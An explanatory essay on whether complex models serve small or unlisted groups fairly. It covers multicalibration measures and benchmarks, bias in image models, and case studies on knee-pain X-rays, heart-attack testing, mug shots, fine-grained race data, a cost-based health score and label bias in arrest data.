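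### Why training may neglect a small group

Training usually ends before the loss reaches its minimum, and the improvements it misses are those that would reduce the total loss least. Suppose a model overstates the risk of a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population by 30 percentage points. Removing that error lowers squared loss by 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018, while removing a five-point error that affects everyone lowers it by 0.05² = 0.0025. An engineer who watches only the total loss would do better to fix the five-point error first, and might never notice the 30-point one.

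Measures of multicalibration also differ in how much weight they give to small groups. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that lies between the two definitions above. It divides each group's calibration error by the error expected by chance, then takes the largest result. Chance error shrinks with the square root of a group's size, so the same calibration error counts for less in a small group, though not in full proportion to its size. The table compares a 30-point error in a 2 per cent group with the same error in everyone, assuming scores are spread similarly in both.

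| Measure | 2 per cent group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within the group (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Worst group, adjusted for noise (Guy and colleagues) | 0.042 | 0.30 |
| Share times error (Błasiok and colleagues) | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| Reduction in squared loss from removing the error | 0.0018 | 0.09 |

Guy and colleagues defend their weighting because, they argue, an unadjusted maximum mostly picks up noise and engineers generally fix large problems before small ones. That suits a company deciding what to repair next, but a member of the 2 per cent group faces a 30-point error whichever measure the company uses.

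Low capacity makes the neglect worse. In the earlier loan example, where older women's actual approval rate was 20 per cent, a model that could only add the effects of age and sex was five points off for each of four equal groups. Now suppose older women are 4 per cent of applicants and the other three groups are 32 per cent each. The additive model with the lowest squared loss predicts 34.5 per cent for older women, 14.5 points too high, but is only 1.8 points off for each of the other groups. More data wouldn't remove these errors. Letting the model use the combination of age and sex would, but it would lower squared loss by only 0.0012.

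*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a general result about models with limited capacity. Suppose every model of some type has an average error of at least m in a group, using any measure of error. If a model's average error outside the group is r times its average error inside, and r is no more than 1, then its overall average error is at least r × m. For example, if no model of that type can get below a 20 per cent error rate in the group, a model with the same error rate inside and outside the group must be wrong at least 20 per cent of the time overall. A bank that needs a lower overall error rate has to accept a higher error rate in the group than outside it, or choose another type of model.

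The result is sound, but its condition is stricter than necessary. The theorem applies only if no model of the given type can do well on the group, even by doing badly on everyone else. The older women in the loan example don't meet this condition, because an additive model could predict exactly 20 per cent for them if it were wrong about other people. Limited capacity can therefore harm groups that the theorem doesn't cover.

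Than also argues that limited data creates disparities even when a perfect rule exists. Small groups are harder to learn about, but the theorem doesn't establish a disparity. It shows that, in the worst case, the expected ratio of the cost outside a group to the cost inside it is at least one quarter. Equal costs give a ratio of 1, which satisfies that bound.

### Logistic regression ties with a neural network

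All these results leave open how well ordinary models do on ordinary data. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*. They used five tabular datasets (including income, credit and mortgage records), two text datasets and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They compared models straight from training with models adjusted afterwards by either ordinary recalibration or a multicalibration algorithm. On the tabular data alone, they ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models.

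The table below gives the calibration error for the worst group in MEPS, an American survey of medical spending with about 10,000 records. To measure a group's error, Hansen and colleagues sorted its members into ten bands by score and averaged the gap between predicted and observed rates, giving more weight to bands with more people. Isotonic regression, an ordinary recalibration method, adjusts scores to match observed rates without changing their order or using group membership.

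| Model | After training | After Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | After isotonic regression | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.094 | 0.122 | 0.089 | 86.3% |
| Neural network | 0.106 | 0.122 | 0.108 | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.106 | 0.122 | 0.109 | 86.6% |
| Decision tree | 0.261 | 0.122 | 0.196 | 85.0% |
| Support vector machine | 0.376 | 0.122 | 0.231 | 85.7% |
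| Naive Bayes | 0.544 | 0.122 | 0.128 | 71.4% |

In these results, higher capacity alone was not enough to serve groups better. The neural network has the same worst-group error as logistic regression, which only adds up separate effects (0.106). The random forest's error is slightly lower, but the difference is within about one or two standard deviations. The decision tree can represent interactions that logistic regression can't, yet its worst-group error is two and a half times as large.

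How a model learns its probabilities seems to matter more here. Logistic regression and the neural network both learn by reducing a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. Naive Bayes treats every input as independent evidence, so when inputs overlap, it counts the same evidence several times and its scores become too extreme. A support vector machine learns to separate two classes, and its raw output isn't a probability.

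Logistic regression has a further advantage in a test like this one. Błasiok and colleagues cite a result that training a linear model on such a loss makes its average prediction correct in every group that is an input. If "female" is an input, for example, the model's average score for women matches the actual rate among women in the training data. Hansen and colleagues built their groups for the tables from input features and combinations of them, so logistic regression was certain to do fairly well on some. The tie doesn't show that logistic regression would match a neural network on a group that depends on a strong interaction.

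The result still counts against the expectation that a complex model will be fairer by default. A bank with data like MEPS would gain nothing measurable for its worst group by replacing logistic regression with a neural network. Neither model did especially well, since an error of 0.106 means that scores in the worst group were off by more than ten percentage points on average. Part of that error is chance, because even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error in a small group.

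The multicalibration algorithm improved the three worst models and made the three best ones worse, leaving all six with exactly the same error and the same accuracy of 83.5 per cent. This suggests that the best setting gave all the training data to the correction and none to the underlying model. The algorithm needs records that the model hasn't fitted, so a bank with 10,000 records has to trade off a better model against a better correction.

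Corrections helped more on other data. On the mortgage records, they cut the worst-group error of the neural network, random forest and logistic regression by 0.03 to 0.05, though the neural network lost about two points of accuracy. On images and text, the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improved the worst group in five of six experiments. In one of these, the worst-group error of an image model for detecting cancer in tissue slides fell from 0.07 to 0.02 on a smoothed version of the measure. Training alone had therefore left clear errors in some of the largest networks in the study. For a language model that classified online comments, however, isotonic regression, which uses no information about groups, cut the same measure from 0.060 to 0.032, while the multicalibration algorithm reached only 0.043.

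### Corrections that find their own groups

Rounding scores is another drawback of the standard correction, as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) explain in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*. The algorithm has to sort people into score bands at each iteration. Narrow bands contain too few people to measure errors reliably, while wide bands can hide errors. The harm from a poor choice of band width can grow with each iteration.

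Niek Tax and colleagues at Meta developed MCGrad to get around this in very large systems. Each round trains a new model to predict the outcome from a person's features and the previous round's score. Nobody has to list the groups, because a decision tree that can split on age, sex and the last score can find "older women who scored between 5 and 10 per cent" and correct their scores together. This is the same correction as in step 3 of the bank example, but the tree finds it by reducing the loss.

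Globus-Harris and Livni Navon showed how the method's guarantees depend on the kind of model used in the rounds. If that model can shift the scores of any group in the collection, the final scores are right on average in every group. If it can also restrict a shift to people within a band of scores, the final model is multicalibrated after its scores are rounded at the end. This guarantee covers the worst group, while earlier theory for the method covered only an average over groups.

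The method still needs data. Standard corrections need a number of records that grows at least as fast as 1/t⁴, where t is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many. At the best possible rate, 1/t³, it takes eight times as many. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon say that their approach doesn't necessarily beat the standard rate, because it avoids the data needed for rounding but needs data to train a more flexible model in each round. A tree is also unlikely to split off a group that makes up 2 per cent of the data if the split hardly lowers the loss. MCGrad can therefore miss a small group, even though it doesn't need groups to be named in advance.

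### Larger image models

If capacity helped unlisted groups, we might expect gaps to shrink as models grow. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared models of different sizes that answer questions about pictures, such as whether a person has wavy hair. The models came from four families released in 2024 and 2025 and had no extra training for the tasks. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family, measured by number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), with results averaged over five datasets.

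| Family | Size (billions of parameters) | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 → 34 | 66.1% → 66.9% | 3.9 → 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 → 72 | 75.7% → 76.3% | 2.9 → 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 61.6% → 74.4% | 10.5 → 3.2 |
| Llama | 11 → 109 | 69.3% → 76.1% | 10.1 → 5.1 |

The gap widened in two families and narrowed in the other two. It also didn't change steadily with size, since the middle-sized Qwen model had a gap of 7.7 points, more than twice that of the smaller and larger Qwen models. Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing a different family improves fairness more than choosing a bigger model from the same family.

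Larger size looks more helpful when measured by worst-group accuracy, which was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in all four families, though by less than one point in LLaVA and Qwen. The Llama figures mix two generations of models, so better training may explain some of the improvement in that family. People in the worst-served group may be better off with a model that is slightly more accurate for them, even if the gap between groups is wider.

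This benchmark doesn't show how larger models affect unlisted subgroups. Tan and colleagues compared groups on one attribute at a time, such as gender or race, and one of the five datasets contains pictures of birds. A larger model could have done better or worse for older women in particular without any change in these figures.

### Remembering rare cases and forgetting them

Another reason to expect high capacity to help rare groups is that it lets a model memorise individual training examples. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a model sometimes has to do this to predict well. Many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of case, which together make up a substantial share of the data. When a kind appears only once in the training data, nothing in the data shows whether that record is typical or an error. A model that fits none of these records will do badly on every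 rare kind.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, and a fifth of the population belongs to 2,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in 10,000. About 736 of these kinds will appear exactly once in the data. About 7.4 per cent of future cases will belong to those kinds, and the model will have only one example of each kind to learn from. A high-capacity model can store all 736 examples alongside the common patterns, but a rule with two variables can't.

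The argument works best when cases of the same kind nearly always have the same outcome. One photograph of a rare bird, for example, helps a model identify the next. In lending, though, some people with the same true risk repay and others default, so memorising records makes rare groups' scores depend on luck. If the only 63-year-old in the data with a new job and a long rental history happened to default, a model that memorised the record would give the next such applicant a very high risk score.

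Compression partly tests the argument, because it leaves a model with less room to store rare cases. Companies compress models to make them cheaper and faster, often by *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, Dey and Kumar (2026) distilled a 53.2-million-parameter model for tabular data into a network with 8,546 parameters. On census income records, which they used to simulate loan decisions, accuracy fell only from 84.95 to 84.50 per cent, but gaps in error rates between racial groups widened.

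This fits the idea that a small model keeps the common patterns and loses some of what it needs for particular groups. But the evidence is limited, because the main results come from a single random seed and the small network differs from the large one in design as well as size. Racial groups are also much larger than the rare kinds in Feldman's argument, so the wider gaps may have another cause. Whatever the cause, a bank that audits a large model and then uses a compressed copy to make decisions has to audit the copy too.

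## What have complex models revealed in practice?

Researchers have used complex models to find errors in a medical grading scale and in emergency doctors' choice of tests, and an unexpected pattern in judges' decisions to jail people. But these findings were partly due to better data, and in one large hospital study, researchers found gaps between groups by using finer race categories, without a complex model.

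### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

Doctors use X-rays to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The scale works like a simple rule, because patients with the same grade count as equally ill. Its inventors developed it decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, or from causes inside the knee that the grade doesn't reflect. The difference matters for treatment, because surgery can't help with a cause outside the knee.

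In 2021 a team of computer scientists, economists and a doctor published a way to separate the two explanations. They trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays alone. If the extra pain came entirely from outside the knee, the X-ray should not help explain it. The team used records on 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, training the network on 2,877 of them and testing it on the rest. They then compared pain among patients with equal severity, as measured first by the standard grade and then by the network's score. The table shows the gaps on a 100-point pain scale.

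| Groups compared | Gap in pain | Gap at equal standard grade | Gap at equal network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The standard grade accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap and the network's score for 43 per cent, which still left more than half of the gap unexplained.

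Little of the improvement came from the network's finer scale. The network gives a continuous score, while the standard grade has only five levels. But when the team cut the network's score into five levels of the same sizes as the grades, it still reduced the racial gap 4.5 times as much as the standard grade did, compared with 4.7 times for the uncut score. The two five-level scales agreed on only 49 per cent of knees, so the main problem with the standard grade was that doctors were putting many knees in the wrong level.

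High capacity helped the network find better levels by letting it learn directly from the pixels. Radiologists' 19 standard measurements, including the grade, explained only 73 per cent of the variation in the network's score, and controlling for them did not weaken the link between the score and pain.

The choice of label also mattered. When the team trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade, it explained 87 per cent of the variation in the grade. A hospital that trained its network on grades would have got a close copy of the grade, presumably missing most of what the grade misses. The team's original network detected something new because they trained it to predict the pain patients reported.

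The racial mix of the training patients also affected the result. The team retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large sets that included them. The score from the network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap by roughly a fifth, which was 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did, compared with 4.9 times on average for the networks whose training sets included Black patients.

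The most serious doubt about the study is that the network might recognise signs of race in an X-ray, learn that Black patients report more pain, and raise their scores for that reason. The racial gap would then shrink without the network having found anything wrong with the knee. The team showed that the score still predicted pain after they took race, income and education into account, and that it predicted pain better than the grade did within each group. These checks show that the network did more than guess race, but not how much of the 43 per cent came from guessing. The network trained without Black patients couldn't have learned that they report more pain, so the reduction of about a fifth is the safest part of the result. The further gain from including Black patients could come from damage that is more common in their knees, or partly from signs of race.

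The result held up fairly well at new hospitals. When the team trained the network at four of the five study sites and tested it at the fifth, the network accounted for 31 per cent of the racial gap on average, compared with 7 per cent for the grade. But the network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain (the grade explained 10 per cent), and the team could not tell which features of the knee it was using.

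They also simulated a rule that offers surgery to patients with severe pain and severe arthritis. When they replaced the grade with the network's score and kept the number of knees classed as severe the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11 to 22 per cent. The team called this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decide and could not test whether the extra patients would benefit.

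### Whom doctors test for a heart attack

The knee study used a model to check a measurement, while *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) used one to check physicians' decisions. When a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and nausea, the cause may be a blocked artery or acid reflux. The tests that can distinguish them cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and the most definitive one carries a risk of stroke. Health economists usually judge such tests by their average value. At the large American hospital in the study, testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, below the common $150,000 threshold for good value.

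The average did not show that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on up to 16,405 facts about each patient to predict whether a test would lead to treatment for a blockage. Testing cost $1.35 million per year of life saved among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, and $46,017 among the fifth with the highest. By the standard of $150,000 per year of life saved, the hospital should not have done 62 per cent of its tests. Yet doctors tested only 38 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk band.

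A doctor who disagrees with a model may be right, because doctors see how a patient looks and read the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity, and the model had neither. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECGs for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of those patients, so the original model had greatly overestimated the risk of untested patients.

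They therefore used the model only to pick out patients whom doctors might have misjudged, and looked at what happened to them. Under clinical guidelines, doctors should consider a test when a patient's chance of death or serious heart trouble within 30 days is above 2 per cent. In the highest of ten risk bands, 15.6 per cent of untested patients died or had serious heart trouble in that time. That band was tiny, but the rate was above 2 per cent in each of the top four bands, which together held 6.9 per cent of untested patients.

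Mullainathan and Obermeyer also used the fact that some hospital shifts test more patients than others, for reasons largely unrelated to which patients arrive. Patients who arrived during high-testing shifts were no healthier on average a year later, but the high-risk patients among them were less likely to die. The estimates imply that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the shifts that test most would cut their death rate over the following year from 7.7 to about 5.2 per cent.

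The doctors seemed to be using too simple a model of risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of risk models with more and more variables. The doctors' choices about whom to test best matched a model with 49 variables, while the test results best matched one with 224. The doctors also relied too much on typical symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. This resembles the stereotyping that Kleinberg and Mullainathan described.

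Capacity helped a lot here, mainly by letting the model use many variables. The comparison between the models with 49 and 224 variables doesn't measure the effect of interactions, because both models only add up separate effects. The model could only identify patients whose doctors might have made mistakes. The evidence that doctors had made mistakes came from the hospital's later records of heart trouble and Social Security data on deaths.

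The study reveals less about discrimination, because only a long list of medical details can identify the neglected subgroup and the demographic differences were small. Relative to their predicted risk, women and older patients got slightly too many tests and Hispanic patients slightly too few. Even these differences depend on how the study defined a positive test, since it counted a test as positive only if doctors went on to treat a blockage. If cardiologists were less willing to treat women after the same test result, the model would underestimate women's risk, and testing them would look more wasteful than it was.

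### Faces that predict jail

Judges who decide whether to jail a defendant before trial are supposed to consider the charge, the criminal record and the risk of flight or further crime. An auditor who suspects bias would normally also check race, sex and age. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone, using cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. This applies the auditing method from the fairness gerrymandering work to pixels instead of a list of protected attributes.

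The face alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in decisions. If the best model with all the available information explained 10 per cent of the total variation, for example, the face would explain up to 5 per cent. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, reports that the mug shot remained highly predictive after controlling for race, skin colour, other demographics and facial features that psychologists had already studied.

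To find out which facial features the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated artificial faces that changed gradually from a low to a high predicted chance of jail, and asked people to describe the difference. Two descriptions stood out, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced". Both features were related to judges' decisions in ways that demographics did not explain, and experts had not known about either.

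Only a high-capacity model could have searched the pixels for a pattern that nobody had named. Once people had named it, anyone could rate faces for grooming and check the result with a simple regression. The finding doesn't prove that judges react to the face itself. A mug shot may show signs of addiction or homelessness, which a judge could learn about in other ways, and some of which may be related to the risk of missing a court date. An auditor would have to settle whether these signs explain the pattern before calling it bias.

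### What "Asian" and "White" leave out

American hospitals often record only a broad racial category, so Indian and Chinese patients both count as Asian. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examined 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital that let patients choose a more specific category. The study divided four broad groups into 26 narrower ones and measured how well five risk scores worked for each. Two of the scores were simple clinical formulas based on age and vital signs such as pulse. The other three were logistic regressions with 64 inputs, one predicting hospital admission, one predicting death or the need for intensive care, and one predicting a return to the emergency department within three days.

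Movva and colleagues compared groups on four measures of performance for each of the three outcomes. In nine of these 12 comparisons, performance varied more among the narrower groups within a broad category than among the four broad categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). For example, the models did worse for Brazilian patients than for white patients as a whole on all three outcomes. An auditor who compared only the broad categories would have missed most of this variation.

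With 26 groups, some as small as 250 patients, some of the differences between groups could have arisen by chance. Movva and colleagues corrected their tests for the number of comparisons. They also repeated the analysis with the broad groups cut down to the size of the narrow ones, and the same nine comparisons came out the same way.

The team found the gaps by using finer categories, not a complex model, and would have found them with almost any score. When they replaced logistic regression with XGBoost, a high-capacity method that combines many decision trees, the two models ranked patients very similarly. Even one of the simple clinical formulas, when used to predict admission or critical illness, did well and badly on much the same groups as the regressions.

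Part of the variation comes from differences in how often each group needs care, much as different default rates gave the town and country borrowers different false positive rates. Brazilian patients needed admission less often than other white patients, and the model missed a larger share of those who did. But differences in need can't explain all of the variation, because the models also ranked patients by risk better within some narrow groups than others, and how well they did so was unrelated to how often the group needed care.

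Movva and colleagues also found that the same information can indicate different risks in different groups. A triage nurse rates every patient's urgency from 1 to 5, and in three of the four broad categories, the link between that rating and the chance of death or intensive care varied among the narrower groups. Because this is an interaction, raising or lowering every score in a narrow group by a fixed amount would leave patients within that group ranked as poorly as before. To improve the ranking, a model would need to be able to fit the interaction and have the narrower categories, or close substitutes for them, among its inputs. XGBoost could fit the interaction, but its inputs did not include the narrower categories. Movva and colleagues left aside the separate dispute over whether medical scores should use race at all.

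Only about 20 per cent of patients had chosen a narrower category, so any similar differences within "White" or "Black" remain hidden for the rest. The results also come from a single hospital.

### Algorithms as detectors of discrimination

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein have argued that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who rejects an applicant may lie about the reason or not know it, and questioning often can't establish the real reason. If an algorithm rejects the applicant, an investigator can resubmit the application with one fact changed and compare the scores. The investigator can also examine which outcome the algorithm's builders chose to predict, which inputs they allowed and which records they trained it on.

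This argument supports automated decisions but doesn't favour complex models over simple ones. The bank's two-variable rule would pass such an inspection in minutes. A model with 300 features takes more work to inspect, because several other features may carry the same information as the one the investigator changes.

The argument also depends on conditions that often aren't met. The first is that someone has stored the data, including the attributes that define the groups. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* reports an audit of a score used in Scotland. In that audit, 11.5 per cent of people had no recorded ethnicity. They were generally older than the others, so leaving them out could distort a comparison between ethnic groups.

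The organisation also has to state what the algorithm is supposed to predict. For instance, an investigator who knows that a health score predicts spending can ask whether spending reflects illness equally well for everyone. Finally, auditors need access, which companies have reasons to refuse.

Cowgill and Tucker (2019) point out in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* that an algorithm may be less biased than the people it replaces, but its remaining bias is easier to see and punish than theirs. A company might respond by correcting the algorithm or by going back to human judgment, where bias is harder to measure. A law that penalises only the bias that auditors can measure could therefore push companies towards the decisions that are hardest to check.

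The heart-attack and mug-shot studies show that investigators can examine human decisions too, without handing them to an algorithm. But hospitals and courts keep unusually good records of whom they dealt with, what they decided and often what happened next. When a manager rejects job applicants, by contrast, there is no record of how well they would have done in the job.

### When the score isn't the cause

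In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist at Princeton, raises a more basic objection. He argues that a model's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, because fairness is a property of the whole decision process, including the officials who use the score and the institution they work for.

His clearest example comes from Kentucky, where judges began to use a risk score when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient in response to the score, while judges in racially mixed cities changed less. Racial bias in the score did not cause the gap. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. An auditor who examined only the score could not have predicted the gap, and making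 the score more accurate for Black defendants would not have changed how city judges responded.

Narayanan adds that an audit for bias can distract from whether a tool works at all. Companies that sell automated hiring tools advertise the bias audits they have passed, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its tool predicts job performance. Journalists tested one product that rates applicants from video and found that the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid work in shops and call centres, so poorer people face them more often than richer people. An audit that compares the applicants for one job can't detect this difference.

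Narayanan also gives an example in which measuring a disparity did not settle what to do about it. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain neighbourhoods, and an investigation found that these areas covered less than half as large a share of Black residents as of white residents. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods for cost and efficiency. The gap was visible without a better model, and Narayanan thinks the public has to decide through politics how much of it a company must remove.

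The objection is strong against audits that examine only the score, but weaker against measurement in general, because researchers discovered the Kentucky pattern by comparing bail decisions by race and county. Cowgill and Tucker are much more hopeful about algorithms than Narayanan, but they also warn that an algorithm's internal properties can mislead, and they want regulators to look at outcomes. Narayanan accepts that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in scattered human decisions. He credits public scrutiny with several corrections, including Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé-screening tool after its gender bias came to light, though he thinks such cases are few.

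Even a large statistical flaw in a risk model may have little effect on people's health. HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* describes work by Madison Coots and colleagues on screening for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Risk estimates that ignored race were substantially miscalibrated across racial and ethnic groups, but correcting them brought only a small clinical benefit.

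A wrong risk estimate does harm only if it changes a decision, and it usually changes decisions about people for whom the benefits and burdens of screening are nearly equal. Suppose screening is worthwhile above a risk of 2 per cent, and a model estimates a risk of 1.5 per cent for 1,000 people whose true risk is 2.5 per cent. The estimate is 40 per cent too low, and none of them gets screened. Screening them would have found 25 cases, but the burden of screening would have equalled the benefit of finding 20, so the net loss is the benefit of finding five cases. This calculation assumes, as the study did, that every screening carries the same burden and every detected case brings the same benefit. If one group gains more from early detection than another, the same miscalibration could do more harm.

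## When does a complex model learn unfairness from its data?

Researchers can correct a miscalibrated screening score because later diagnoses show who had the disease. But the records often don't contain the outcome that matters. Hospitals record what they spend on a patient but not how much care the patient needed, and police forces record arrests but not all crimes. Engineers in these cases train the model on a *proxy label*, a recorded outcome that stands in for the real one. If the proxy differs systematically from the real outcome, it has *label bias*. If the difference varies between groups, a model with more capacity can learn it more exactly.

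### A health score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm, using records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's costs the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

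The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe.

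The gap arose because a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as patients' mistrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. They conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

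Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the white patient will cost $12,000 next year and the Black patient $10,200. A crude model that predicts $11,100 for both gives them the same priority. A model that predicts both costs exactly puts the white patient first. The second model predicts spending more accurately but is worse at identifying who needs help. A crude model isn't necessarily fairer, though, because a rule that used only last year's spending would also favour the white patient.

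Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
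| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, without requiring a new type of model or information about race. As in the knee-pain study, the choice of what to predict mattered more than how well the model predicted it.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Some of that reduction was to be expected, because the test counted illnesses and the new label included a prediction of health. The study's more widely quoted result,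 a rise in the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The simulation swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

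### Adding a postcode to a model of arrests

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that adding a variable can make a model worse at predicting the outcome of interest when the label is only a proxy for it. For example, a variable can improve predictions of arrest while making the same scores worse as predictions of crime. Many engineers risk this by including every variable they have, on the assumption that a well-trained model should ignore useless ones.

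Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one postcode and a quarter in another. Residents of both commit an average of six offences a year, and each person's total next year will be halfway between their total last year and that average. Now take two people who each had two arrests last year.

| | Heavily policed postcode | Lightly policed postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
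| Offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives these two people the same score. If the model also uses the postcode, it correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, and a judge who reads the score as a risk of crime will detain the less risky of the two. The postcode does help predict crime, because two arrests in the heavily policed area represent fewer offences than two arrests elsewhere. But a model trained to predict arrests raises the first person's score because of the postcode, when a model trained to predict crime would lower it.

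For the general result, let Y be the true outcome (crime), Y′ the proxy (arrest), X the variables already in the model and Z the extra one. The simple model predicts Y′ from X alone, and the complex model's prediction, Ŷ, uses both X and Z. Adding Z changes the mean squared error in predicting the *true* outcome by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y\mid X)\bigr]-2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat Y, Y\mid X)\bigr].$$

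The first term is how much Z spreads out the scores of people who match on X. The second is twice the extent to which that spread follows the true outcome. If the spread follows the true outcome too weakly, or moves in the opposite direction, the total is positive and the extra variable does harm. When Z enters the complex model as a single added term, a simpler test is enough. Z should be left out if, among people who match on X, its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. The postcode meets this condition.

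Opposite signs are sufficient, but not necessary, for leaving out a variable to reduce the error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a set of equations for neighbourhood, offending and arrests. With the values they chose, the signs are opposite only while the correlation between neighbourhood and offending is below about 0.09, but the equations imply that leaving neighbourhood out reduces the error until the correlation reaches about 0.38. Beyond that point, neighbourhood predicts offending well enough to be worth including, even in a model of arrests.

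More variables also help when the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that if the noise is independent of all the inputs, adding variables never increases the expected error in predicting the true outcome. If clerks lose arrest records at random, for example, the engineer can include every variable. Extra variables can do harm when they help to predict the errors in the proxy.

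Their test on real criminal records used 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. The simple model used age and the number of earlier arrests, and the complex one added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who later committed crimes without being caught, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The simple model predicted offending better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend again than people of the same age and record arrested elsewhere. The complex model did better when they assumed that people arrested in those districts were sufficiently more likely to offend again. The data can't show which assumption is right, so the test can't establish which model a court should use.

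The health data provide stronger evidence because they include a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their patients' records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. This result supports choosing variables carefully rather than using simple rules, since 128 inputs is still a lot. Replacing cost with a better label would address the problem more directly.

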